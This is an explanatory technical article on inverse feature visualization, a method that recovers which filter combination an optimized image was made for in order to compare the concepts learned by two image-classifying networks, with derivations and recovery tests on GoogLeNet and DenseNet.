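# Comparing the concepts two neural networks have learned by translating feature visualizations of their convolution filters

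## The problem and the 2020 proposal

A neural network that classifies photographs passes each image through a sequence of layers. During training, the layers near the input come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those further in to textures and parts of objects. Two such networks can reach the same accuracy using the same patterns or different ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that models with similar outputs may still have dissimilar inner representations, so finding out what two networks have in common requires comparing their inner layers.

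Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proposed using images to compare the concepts two networks have learned. The first network is used to generate an image of a pattern it detects, and a calculation on the second network then finds which of that network's patterns the image would represent. They tested the calculation within single networks and left the comparison between networks for later.

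### Filters, channels and feature responses

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolution filter is a small set of learned weights, covering perhaps 3 by 3 positions, that slides across this grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then usually applies a simple function to the sum, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, and the activations at all positions form one channel, in effect a map of where the pattern occurs.

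A layer applies many filters in parallel, and each filter produces one channel. The layer that Reinbold and Westermann examined first, in the image classifier GoogLeNet, has 512 filters and therefore 512 channels. Filters in the next layer slide across those channels instead of the pixels. Each of these filters processes all the incoming channels at once because it has to detect combinations of lower-level patterns, as Quinton and Chin explain in their lecture slides, *CPEN400D Part12 convolutional neural networks*.

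A whole map is unwieldy for comparing filters, and one number per filter is enough. The list of these numbers for a given image is the feature response. Averaging a channel over all positions to get this number fails for a filter that detects edges by subtracting one side from the other, since the contributions cancel everywhere except at the border of the image. Taking only the activation at the centre avoids the cancelling, but the result depends on how much of the image that position covers, which differs between layers and between network designs. Reinbold and Westermann therefore take the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and average those, a method they chose with network comparison in mind.

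The 2020 proposal aims to compare features, where a feature is a single filter or a weighted combination of the filters in one layer. It allows combinations because single filters do not always correspond to a single idea. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a unit of GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. They also found that random combinations of units often look interpretable, though less often than single units do.

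### How feature visualization makes an image

Feature visualization, for which activation maximization is another name, produces an image that strongly excites a chosen feature. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay frozen and the pixels change. It starts from random noise. The network computes the response $a$ of the chosen feature to the current image $x_t$, and then the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the response. Each pixel moves a little in that direction, and the cycle repeats:

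$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. This is gradient ascent, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the rule in this form.

Used alone, the rule increases the response but fills the image with fine-grained noise in which a person can recognize nothing. Most subsequent work on feature visualization has aimed to suppress this noise. Olah and colleagues relate it to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. One approach is to add an image prior, a term or operation that favours images with some property of natural ones. For instance, it may penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step, though this blurs genuine edges too.

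Random transformations are the other common tool. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before computing the gradient. A noise pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid then loses its effect, while an edge or a texture mostly keeps it. Researchers can go further and generate the image with a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to know which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

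Reinbold and Westermann's version takes as its input a target objective, a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one weight per filter that specifies which feature to excite. A single filter corresponds to a vector with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The process searches for the image $I^*$ whose feature response $\mathbf{y}_I$ scores highest against that vector,

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \, S(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_I),$$

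and this image is the realization of the target objective. The score $S$ rewards a strong response along $\mathbf{x}$. In most of their experiments it also contains a cosine term, a factor that rewards the image for exciting the chosen feature and little else. Without some such factor the image can miss its mark: Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the class "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and that the unit the image was meant for need not be the most active one in its layer.

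### Why filters do not line up between networks

The numbering of filters within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks cannot be compared by matching filter 17 of one with filter 17 of the other. Swapping filters 17 and 403, along with the weights the next layer applies to their two channels, leaves the network's output unchanged. *Model Merging* (2026) states that a layer with $d$ units has $d!$ equivalent orderings, and that the counts for all the layers multiply. For a single layer of 512 filters, the count has 1,167 digits. There is no reason to expect two networks that start training from different random weights to end up with the same ordering.

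Comparing raw weights is hardly better, for two reasons. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes, alongside the reordering of channels, a freedom of scale in networks that use ReLU. Doubling a filter's incoming weights and constant offset, and halving the weights applied to its output, leaves the network's function unchanged. A comparison could correct for that. The more serious problem is that weights beyond the first layer only have meaning relative to the layer before. In the first layer, both networks take red, green and blue as input. In the fifth, a filter's weights apply to channels whose content and order are specific to its network, so two filters that detect the same texture may have unrelated weights, or even different numbers of weights.

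The usual remedy is to compare the networks' activations on a shared set of images instead of their weights. Klabunde and colleagues describe the common set-up as a table for each network, with one row per image and one column per neuron or filter. Two filters count as similar if their columns rise and fall together, and a researcher can pair each filter in one network with the filter in the other that it correlates with most strongly. Other measures compare whole layers without pairing filters. The widely used centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far images that one layer represents similarly are also similar in the other layer. The score is 1 when the two representations align perfectly and 0 when they "span orthogonal subspaces" (*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, 2025), meaning they share no direction of variation. Neither approach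 depends on the order of the filters.

### Stripes and crosses

Reinbold and Westermann object that such comparisons measure how filters behave on one finite set of images, without accounting for which patterns the filters are sensitive to. In their example, a picture of stripes may activate a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. If the shared images contain stripes but no crosses, the two detectors' activations match, so they are counted as the same.

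Under their alternative, an image represents only the features that no other image could excite more strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture of stripes produces a response of 5 in both detectors, that 5 is the stripe detector's maximum, and that a picture of crosses would raise the cross detector's response to 9. The picture of stripes then represents the stripe feature but not the cross feature. Both detectors have the same activation on that picture, so telling them apart requires checking whether changing the picture could raise either response.

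The strength of this objection depends on the images. A large and varied set of photographs will contain crosses somewhere, and correlation would then separate the two detectors. The objection still applies to patterns that are rare in photographs or that nearly always occur together. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where it is unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. An optimized image can in principle settle this because, as Olah and colleagues argue, optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

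Reinbold and Westermann also complained that there was no evidence that representations which behave similarly on one set of images do so on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) partly filled that gap in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of a pair of models often changed with the dataset. Relative similarities were fairly consistent across datasets for models that learn without labels, but less so for ordinary image classifiers, a category that includes GoogLeNet. These results support the general worry that the choice of images affects the conclusion. They are weaker evidence about stripes and crosses, because the study compared whole representations, for classifiers typically in the layer just before the output, and did not match individual filters.

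### The proposal

Reinbold and Westermann's route from a feature in network A to a feature in network B has four steps.

1. Choose a feature in A, which means writing down its target objective.
2. Run feature visualization on A to obtain the realization, an image that excites the feature as strongly as possible.
3. Give this image to B and apply inverse feature visualization, which recovers the target objective in B that would have led to the same image.
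4. Treat the two features as, in their phrase, "representing the same semantic concept".

The key step is the third, inverse feature visualization. It looks for the combination of B's filters whose response to the image is already at a peak, so that no small change to the pixels would increase it. In practice, it solves for the combination whose gradient with respect to the pixels is closest to zero. Finding the single filter in B that responds most to the image would be simpler, but would repeat the mistake of the stripes and crosses. The result is a vector with one weight per filter of B, so the two layers can differ in size, and a pattern that a single filter detects in A may be spread across several filters in B.

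Reinbold and Westermann tested this procedure only within single networks, using the same network to make each image and to invert it. They used GoogLeNet, a smaller classifier called DenseNet, and SRNet, a network that sharpens low-resolution images of surfaces. To check a recovered feature, they optimized the image further for that feature and measured the change with SSIM, a score for how similar two images are in structure, where 1 means identical.

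They acknowledged that an image that is optimal for one network will generally not be optimal for another and may not even be close. This is a problem because their calculation needs an image near a peak, and the size of a gradient does not determine how far away the peak is. They suggested building image priors and random transformations into the inversion so that it would depend less on noise and on the peculiarities of one network. They also wondered whether the method could recover a known reordering or rescaling of a network's filters. Reordering should be the easy case, since a shuffled copy of A computes the same function and so has its peaks at the same images, which is not guaranteed for two separately trained networks.

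### What has to hold for it to work

The proposal rests on four assumptions, and each of them could fail while the others hold.

First, each image must correspond to only one feature. If two different target objectives lead to the same image, it is impossible to calculate which one produced it. Reinbold and Westermann acknowledge that different objectives can produce the same image. The simplest example is a dead filter, which never responds to any input. Adding it to a target objective does not change the image.

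The image also has to show what the feature detects, but an optimized image is a single extreme example, and a feature may respond to several kinds of thing. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualization suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several deliberately different images for it and checked them against photographs, they found that it responded mostly to fur texture, and also to a spoon with a similar texture and colour. A comparison based on the original image could pair this unit with a detector of dogs' heads in the other network.

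Then an image made for A has to be informative about B. The noise that gradient ascent produces seems to come partly from how a network skips positions and pools neighbouring activations as it shrinks its feature maps, which varies between designs. An image may therefore activate a feature in A through patterns that B hardly responds to, even if B has a detector for the same thing.

Finally, B must have a counterpart to A's feature. The inversion returns whichever weighted combination of B's filters fits best, even if the fit is poor. If A has learned to detect crosses and B has not, the calculation will still return a feature, so a usable method would also need a way to tell a poor fit from a real match.

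## How an image is turned back into the feature it was made for

Inverse feature visualization searches for the target objective whose score has the flattest slope at the given image, because feature visualization ends near a peak of the target objective's score. Feature visualization starts from random noise, so one target objective can lead to several images. Reinbold and Westermann therefore define the answer as a maximum likelihood estimate, the target objective under which the process would have been most likely to produce the given image. They can't readily compute this probability, but they can compute the slope, so in practice they look for a slope of zero.

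### The score

The slope depends on the score that the image maximizes, which is

$$S(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y} \cdot \left(\frac{\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|}\right)^k .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the target objective, $\mathbf{y}$ is the feature response, $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ is its length as a vector, and $k$ is a non-negative integer. The target objective always has length 1, so it specifies only a direction among the filters.

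The factor $\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}$ is the sum of each filter's response times its weight in the target objective. When the target is a single filter, the factor is that filter's response. It increases as the image excites the feature more strongly, regardless of how filters with zero weight respond.

The fraction in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the target objective and the response. It equals 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Raising it to the power $k$ gives the cosine term, which favors images that excite little besides the feature. Setting $k = 0$ removes this term.

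Suppose a layer has two filters and the target is the first, so $\mathbf{x} = (1, 0)$. One image produces the response $(5, 5)$ and another produces $(4, 1)$. Without the cosine term, the first image scores 5 and the second scores 4. With the cosine term and $k = 2$, the first image's score falls to 2.5, because half of the squared length of its response comes from the wrong filter, while the second's falls only to about 3.8.

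Reinbold and Westermann took this family of scores from Lucid, a software library for feature visualization, and mostly used $k = 2$. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the combinations of activations that occur in GoogLeNet, uses the same form and describes it as slightly non-standard. The usual choice is the plain product $\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}$, and the cosine makes the score depend more on angle. The toolbox Xplique also uses a power of 2 by default, according to its documentation page *Feature Visualization*.

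### From pixels to slope

The score depends on the response, which depends on the image. The Jacobian, written $D\mathbf{y}$, describes how the response of every filter in the layer changes with any small change in the image. It is a matrix with one row for each filter and one column for each number that makes up the image. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which filter $i$'s response changes as number $j$ increases. An entry of 3 means that raising the number by 0.01 raises the response by about 0.03.

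The columns contain the unrestricted numbers that Reinbold and Westermann optimize, which a sigmoid function then squeezes into pixel values between 0 and 1. Optimizing the pixels directly would spoil the argument about slopes, because pixels have to stay within that range. An image can then be optimal even though the slope at a pure white pixel is not zero, since the score would rise only if that pixel could get brighter. One side effect of the sigmoid is that pixels close to pure black or white carry little information about the target objective, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and the slope is close to zero for any target objective.

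To get the slope of the score, write $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{y}/\|\mathbf{y}\|$ for the response scaled to length 1, and $q = \mathbf{x}^T\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ for the cosine. The quotient rule gives the gradient of the cosine with respect to the response:

$$\nabla q = \frac{\mathbf{x} - q\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|}.$$

The numerator is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ perpendicular to the response $\mathbf{y}$, because scaling up all responses by the same factor changes the length of $\mathbf{y}$ but not its angle to any other vector.

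The score is $\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y} \cdot q^k$, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla S = q^k\,\mathbf{x} + k\,q^k\,(\mathbf{x} - q\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}) = (k+1)\,q^k\left(\mathbf{x} - \frac{k}{k+1}\,q\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}\right).$$

Since $q\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is the same as $\bar{\mathbf{y}}\bar{\mathbf{y}}^T\mathbf{x}$, the bracket is a matrix times $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\nabla S = (k+1)\,q^k\,Z\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad Z = I - \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}\bar{\mathbf{y}}^T,$$

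where $I$ is the identity matrix. The chain rule then carries the slope back to the image by multiplying with the Jacobian:

$$\text{slope of the score} = (k+1)\,q^k \cdot \mathbf{x}^T Z\, D\mathbf{y}.$$

$Z$ and $D\mathbf{y}$ depend only on the image and the network, not on $\mathbf{x}$, so one can compute them without knowing which feature the image was made for. The unknown target objective enters only through the linear product $\mathbf{x}^T Z D\mathbf{y}$ and the scalar in front of it.

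That number needs some care, because it is zero whenever $k > 0$ and $q = 0$. Every target objective perpendicular to the response then gives a slope of zero, and in a layer of 512 filters there is a 511-dimensional space of them. None of them is a peak. For even $k$ they are saddle points, and for odd $k$ they are minima with a score of zero. Reinbold and Westermann drop the factor, which removes these false answers and leaves the condition

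$$\mathbf{x}^T Z\, D\mathbf{y} = 0.$$

### Solving for the feature

The condition contains one equation for each number in the image and one unknown for each filter. A 224-by-224 colour image and GoogLeNet's 512 filters give 150,528 equations in 512 unknowns. With so many more equations than unknowns, an arbitrary image will normally have no exact solution apart from $\mathbf{x} = 0$, but an image at a peak should have a nonzero one. In practice the optimization stops slightly short of the peak, so the calculation minimizes the length of $\mathbf{x}^T Z D\mathbf{y}$ over all vectors $\mathbf{x}$ of length 1.

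This is a standard problem in linear algebra, and the singular value decomposition solves it. For any matrix $M$ with one row per filter, the decomposition provides a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \dots$, the left-singular vectors, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$ that gives the length of $\mathbf{u}_j^T M$. Any candidate can be written as a mixture $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j c_j \mathbf{u}_j$, and then

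$$\|\mathbf{x}^T M\|^2 = \sum_j c_j^2\, \sigma_j^2 .$$

The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the sum is smallest when all the weight is on the left-singular vector with the smallest singular value. That vector is the recovered target objective when $M = Z D\mathbf{y}$.

The solution does not determine the sign of $\mathbf{x}$, since $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$ give slopes of equal length. Reinbold and Westermann count both as the same answer when they measure errors. For $k = 2$, the sign is easy to choose afterwards. Reversing $\mathbf{x}$ reverses the sign of the score, so only the version with a positive $\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}$ can belong to an image that excites its feature.

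The zero-slope condition holds at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak, and the calculation cannot distinguish the two because it uses only first derivatives. It therefore relies on gradient ascent having gone uphill. Networks with ReLU also have kinks, points where the slope jumps, and a score can peak at a kink without its slope ever being zero. The derivation does not show how much this matters for real images.

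### An example with one pixel

Invented numbers make the calculation small enough to do by hand. Take a layer with two filters, an image with a single pixel, and $k = 2$. The response, scaled to length 1, is $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = (0.8, 0.6)$. The Jacobian has just one column, $(24, 43)$: brightening the pixel raises the first filter's response at a rate of 24 and the second's at a rate of 43. With $k/(k+1) = 2/3$,

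$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{2}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.573 & -0.32 \\ -0.32 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z\,D\mathbf{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-singular vectors are $(0, 1)$, with singular value 25, and $(1, 0)$, with singular value 0. The recovered target objective is therefore $(1, 0)$, the first filter alone. The feature response points 37° away from it, so anyone who took the response as the answer would conclude that the image represents a mixture of both filters.

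The image can be optimal for the first filter even though brightening the pixel would excite that filter more, because brightening it also lowers the cosine term. Suppose the response has length 1 and the pixel becomes brighter by 0.001. The first filter's response rises from 0.8 to 0.824, a gain of 3 percent. The length of the whole response grows by about 4.5 percent, mostly because of the second filter, so the cosine falls by about 1.5 percent. When $k = 2$, the cosine is squared, and its square falls by about 3 percent, which cancels the gain.

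The example is unrealistic in that its one pixel and two filters give a single equation in two unknowns, so an exact solution exists for any image, even one that nobody optimized. A real image gives more equations than unknowns, which is why a near-zero slope is informative.

### Solutions that fit every image

Some target objectives have a slope of zero for every image, so a calculation that minimizes the size of the slope will return them too. A dead filter, for instance, has a row of zeros in the Jacobian. Adding one to the example as a third filter changes $Z D\mathbf{y}$ to $(0, 25, 0)$. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ still satisfies the condition, but so do $(0, 0, 1)$ and every mixture of the two.

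Reinbold and Westermann found a less obvious case in DenseNet's classification layer, which has ten outputs, one for each class. The softmax function converts these outputs to probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to all ten outputs. Because training also penalized large weights, the network presumably learned not to shift all its outputs together. As a result, the sum of the ten outputs hardly depends on the image, and the vector with ten equal entries gives a slope close to zero everywhere. A second DenseNet, trained without any examples of class 4, had this direction and also a dead output for the missing class.

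The remedy is to search only the critical space $C$, which contains the feature directions perpendicular to all trivial ones. A direction $\mathbf{w}$ is trivial if $\mathbf{w}^T D\mathbf{y} = 0$ for all images, because it would then count as a solution for every image. For the DenseNet trained on all ten classes, $C$ has nine dimensions, and for the one that never saw class 4, it has eight. In the example with a dead filter, $C$ consists of the first two directions, and the calculation returns the first filter again.

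The restriction applies to $Z\mathbf{x}$ rather than $\mathbf{x}$ because the slope is $(Z\mathbf{x})^T D\mathbf{y}$. A trivial direction $\mathbf{w}$ therefore causes trouble when $Z\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}$, and the $\mathbf{x}$ that satisfies this varies with the image because $Z$ does. This adds little work because the inverse of $Z$ has a simple formula, $Z^{-1} = I + k\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}\bar{\mathbf{y}}^T$. With this formula, every permitted $\mathbf{x}$ can be written as $U\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ has length 1. The problem is then the same as before, with the smaller matrix $U^T Z D\mathbf{y}$ in place of $Z D\mathbf{y}$.

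However, the calculation cannot recover any part of the original target objective that lay outside the permitted space. If an image were made for a live filter and a dead one in equal parts, the calculation could recover only the live one.

### Estimating the critical space

Checking every possible image is out of the question, and Reinbold and Westermann did not want to derive the trivial directions from the weights, because that would tie the method to particular network designs. They estimate the critical space from samples instead:

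1. Draw random target objectives, run feature visualization for each, and compute the Jacobian at each resulting image.
2. For each Jacobian, collect the left-singular vectors whose singular values fall below a chosen fraction of the largest one. These span the directions that are nearly trivial for that image.
3. Merge the resulting spaces two at a time. Pair up the directions in which the two spaces come closest to each other, discard pairs that are 45° or more apart, and replace each remaining pair with a direction in between. A space that already combines many samples gets more weight.
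4. When one space is left, take everything perpendicular to it as the critical space.

An exact intersection would keep almost no directions, because they would have to coincide perfectly. Rounding errors, unfinished training and the randomness of the optimization all disturb the Jacobians, so a direction that is trivial in principle comes out slightly different for each image.

The procedure depends on the chosen fraction and the order of merging. For DenseNet's classification layer, Reinbold and Westermann used 32 sampled Jacobians and searched for all the fractions that led to critical spaces of different sizes. They recommend keeping the space that best recovers known target objectives. This is possible for any network one can run, because one can always generate new images for it from known objectives. In a comparison between two networks, the samples would have to come from network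 B, since the trivial directions belong to the network that inverts the image.

### From a map to one number per filter

The method used to reduce a filter's activation map to one number also affects whether the inversion can work. Averaging the map without a nonlinear step first destroys most of what distinguishes one filter from another.

The Sobel filter, a classic edge detector, shows why. Its weights are

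$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As the filter slides over the image, each of its nine weights multiplies every pixel away from the border once. Averaging the map adds up a pixel's nine contributions, which cancel because the weights sum to zero. Apart from border effects, the average is therefore the same for an image full of edges as for a blank one. If a filter's weights do not sum to zero, the average is the sum of the weights times the image's average brightness, again apart from border effects. Reinbold and Westermann describe this problem when they warn that any filter would degenerate into a detector of colour patches with some pattern at the border.

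The loss also appears in the Jacobian. Suppose a first layer has 64 filters that take red, green and blue as input. If the response is a plain average of the convolution's output, all 64 responses are combinations of only three numbers, the average red, green and blue of the image. Ignoring the border, at least 61 independent directions among the filters then have a slope of zero for every image. Removing them with a critical space would leave at most three dimensions for comparing 64 filters.

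Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods before averaging prevents this. A single row of pixels is enough to see it:

- The pixels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, a white bar on black.
- A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0.
- The plain average of these is 0, as it would be for a blank row.
- The maxima of each three neighbouring values are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.5.

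The maximum keeps the rising edge and discards the falling edge, so the two no longer cancel. It has to come before the average, because the positive and negative values can't be separated after they cancel. Where a ReLU or max-pooling step in the network has already introduced a nonlinearity, a plain average may be enough, though Reinbold and Westermann recommend including a nonlinear step anyway.

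### The cost

Most of the extra computation goes into the Jacobian. A backward pass, which also computes gradients in training, gives the derivatives of one number with respect to the whole image. The feature response has one number per filter, so a layer of 512 filters needs one forward pass and 512 backward passes for each image.

The full matrix for GoogLeNet has 512 rows and 150,528 columns. Multiplying it by its transpose gives a 512 by 512 matrix, so the full matrix does not have to be decomposed directly. The eigenvector of the smaller matrix with the smallest eigenvalue is the required left-singular vector. The running time grows with the number of values in the image times the square of the number of filters, or with the cube of the number of filters if that is larger.

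On a single graphics card of the time, Reinbold and Westermann took about 0.7 seconds per image to compute GoogLeNet's Jacobian and 0.2 seconds to compute the solution, compared with 17.3 seconds to make the image. For 342 filters in DenseNet, which uses much smaller images, the times were 0.3, 0.1 and 2.0 seconds. Inversion is much faster than feature visualization, so computing time is unlikely to prevent a layer-by-layer comparison of two networks.

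### What the power k does to the answer

The matrix $Z$ leaves components perpendicular to the response unchanged and shrinks the component along the response by a factor of $k+1$, so to a third for $k = 2$. This flattens the slope in that direction, so the solution moves towards the feature response as $k$ grows.

In the limit of very large $k$, $Z$ removes the direction of the response completely, and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ itself becomes a solution for any image whatever. The one-pixel example shows the transition. Keeping its response and Jacobian fixed and changing only the assumed $k$ gives these results:

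| Assumed $k$ | $Z\,D\mathbf{y}$ | Recovered feature | Angle to the feature response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (24, 43) | (0.87, −0.49) | 66° |
| 2 | (0, 25) | (1, 0) | 37° |
| 10 | (−8.7, 18.5) | (0.90, 0.43) | 12° |
| very large | (−12, 16) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0° |

This agrees with how the score behaves when an image is made from an objective. With a large $k$, feature visualization optimizes for images whose response points almost exactly along the target objective, so the response would be a good estimate of that objective.

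This limit is unattractive for comparing networks because it returns the list of activations, which the inversion was meant to improve on. Setting $k = 0$ avoids this bias toward the activations, but the recovered features became unreliable in layers with many filters. The usual setting of $k = 2$ lies in between, and some of its reliability may come from keeping the result closer to the activations.

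The table also shows that the same image leads to different features under different assumptions. Inverting an image requires the score that produced it.

### A direction among filters

The recovered vector may be close to a single filter, with one weight near 1 and the rest near 0, but nothing in the derivation makes this more likely. Weights can also be negative, as in the first row of the table.

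*Feature Visualization* gives an example where a mixture can be the right answer. Adding a unit for "black and white" to a unit for mosaics produced a visualization of a black-and-white mosaic. If network A had one filter for black-and-white mosaics and network B had these two units, the correct counterpart in B would be their sum. Picking only the unit with the largest weight would give a simpler match but lose either the mosaic or the black and white.

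The weights also depend on the scale of each filter. Without the cosine term, doubling the first filter's responses and halving its weight leaves the score unchanged. The same feature can therefore have weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ in one network and, after rescaling to length 1, $(0.45, 0.89)$ in another that computes the same thing but whose first filter responds twice as strongly. This does not affect features that consist of a single filter, but the filters in a mixture seem to need a common scale before anyone draws strong conclusions from their individual weights. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that a related correction, which evens out the spread of activations in different directions, can improve the visualizations.

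### Which networks and scores the derivation covers

The algebra does not depend on convolution. It only needs a response that changes smoothly, at least almost everywhere, as the input numbers are adjusted in small steps. Convolution only determines which activations are grouped as one feature, and Reinbold and Westermann skipped the grouping for DenseNet's ten class outputs because each was already a single number. The input can be a greater obstacle than the network. SRNet, which sharpens images of surfaces, takes a mask whose values are either −1 or 1. A slope is undefined when there are no values in between, so they either fixed the mask or allowed it to take any value from −1 to 1.

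The restriction to one family of scores is harder to remove. Feature visualization with an image prior maximizes the score minus a penalty, so at the best image the score's slope equals the penalty's slope rather than zero. The factor $(k+1)q^k$, which contains the unknown $\mathbf{x}$, then no longer drops out of the condition. The problem is still linear for $k = 0$ but not for $k = 2$. Random transformations cause a similar complication because they make the score an average over many shifted and rotated copies of the image, each with its own value of $q$.

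Some newer methods do not maximize activations. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until each channel's activations are distributed much as they are for a set of reference images, such as training photographs of one class or the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. No vector of filter weights enters the slope of this objective linearly, so inverting such an image would require a different derivation.

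## Recovery tests within a single network

To test inverse feature visualization, Reinbold and Westermann chose features, made an image for each, and checked whether the method could recover the feature from its image. In GoogLeNet, the recovered features were typically about 10° from the originals. But this accuracy depended heavily on the cosine term, and they made the images without the constraints that make a visualization readable.

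### Images with known answers

The main test used inception4c, a layer of 512 filters in the middle of GoogLeNet. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that visualizations from this layer suggest things such as eyes, leaves and water, which many of the network's classes share. Reinbold and Westermann made 300 images, 150 for single filters and 150 for sampled target objectives, most of which were weighted mixtures.

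Reinbold and Westermann varied how concentrated the weights were in the mixtures, because a random direction in 512 dimensions gives some weight to nearly every filter, whereas people who use feature visualization mostly want to see one filter or a few. They measured concentration with Hoyer sparseness, which equals 1 when one filter has all the weight and 0 when all filters have equal weight. A random direction among 512 filters scores about 0.2, and an equal mixture of 140 of them scores about 0.5. For each mixture, they drew a value between 0 and 1 and adjusted a random vector until its sparseness matched. All the weights were zero or positive, so the tests do not cover features with negative weights, even though the calculation can return them.

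Each image took 3,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for every number in the image, followed by 500 steps of L-BFGS, which also estimates how the slope is changing and can therefore get closer to the peak. The inversion assumes that the slope has reached zero, so it needs more precision than an image meant only for viewing.

### An error of 10° instead of 45°

The recovered objective was about 10° from the true one, with very few outliers. The feature response was about 45° away and varied much more. The corresponding cosines are roughly 0.98 and 0.7.

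An error of 10° is small for an image made for a single filter. The right filter gets a weight of 0.98, while the other 511 share the remaining 3 percent of the squared length and typically have weights below 0.01, so it is easy to tell which filter the image was made for.

For many of the single-filter images, though, picking the most active filter would probably have given the right answer without inversion. When the cosine between the feature response and a single-filter target exceeds 0.71, that filter accounts for more than half of the response's squared length, so no other filter can be more active. The average cosine was about 0.7. Reinbold and Westermann measured angles and did not count how often each method identified the right filter. The advantage of inversion is clearer for mixtures, where every weight matters and a 45° error distorts many of them.

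Reinbold's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Measures for Processing and Exploring Large-Scale Data Domains* (2022), states that the method can identify the neurons for which visualizations were generated. The tests support this, but they don't show how much better the method does this than simply reading off the activations. The thesis includes three other papers in their published versions but this one only as a preprint, so the experiments had apparently not appeared in a journal or conference volume by mid-2022.

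### Optimizing the image again

A small angle does not guarantee that the image is at a peak of the recovered objective. Reinbold and Westermann checked this separately by optimizing the finished image for another 500 steps and using SSIM to measure how much it changed. If the image is already at a peak, further optimization should change it little. They ran this test with four objectives: the true one, the recovered one, the feature response and a random one.

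Almost all the images stayed nearly the same with the recovered objective, but they changed far more with the feature response, in many cases about as much as with a random objective. Pixel-by-pixel comparisons also showed that the feature response added fine-grained changes of the same size as those from a random feature. This supports the argument about stripes and crosses, that an image can strongly activate a feature without being the best image for it.

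Reinbold and Westermann connect the result to DeepDream, a Google technique from 2015 that alters a picture by amplifying whatever a layer already detects in it. DeepDream produces dramatic changes because the activations an ordinary picture produces are not already at a peak.

Even when an image was optimized again for its own true objective, the SSIM was below 1. Adam relies on averages of past gradients, which it lacks when it restarts, so its first steps can push an image off a precarious peak. The image may then settle on a quite different one. Reinbold and Westermann called an image unstable if its SSIM fell below 0.7 in this test.

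The check is useful because it does not require knowing the true objective. Someone with an image of unknown origin cannot measure the error in degrees, but can optimize the image for the recovered objective and see whether the image changes. In GoogLeNet, the few badly recovered objectives also produced visible changes.

### The DenseNet classification layers

The same calculation failed in the classification layers of two DenseNets. Both networks sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, but one was trained without any examples of class 4. Reinbold and Westermann used 300 targets for each network, ten single outputs and 290 sampled ones, and the recovered objectives did not resemble the targets.

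To find out why, they expressed every true target as a mixture of left-singular vectors, ordered from the flattest slope to the steepest, and averaged the squared coefficients. The calculation always returns the vector with the flattest slope, so it works when the true targets lie almost entirely along that vector, as they did in GoogLeNet. In the DenseNet with ten classes, the first vector was the trivial all-ones direction, and the true targets lay largely along the second. In the other DenseNet, they lay largely along the third, because the dead output for class 4 provided a second trivial direction.

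Removing the trivial directions, one in the first network and two in the second, made recovery accurate. When Reinbold and Westermann removed only the all-ones direction from the second network, recovery still failed because one trivial direction remained.

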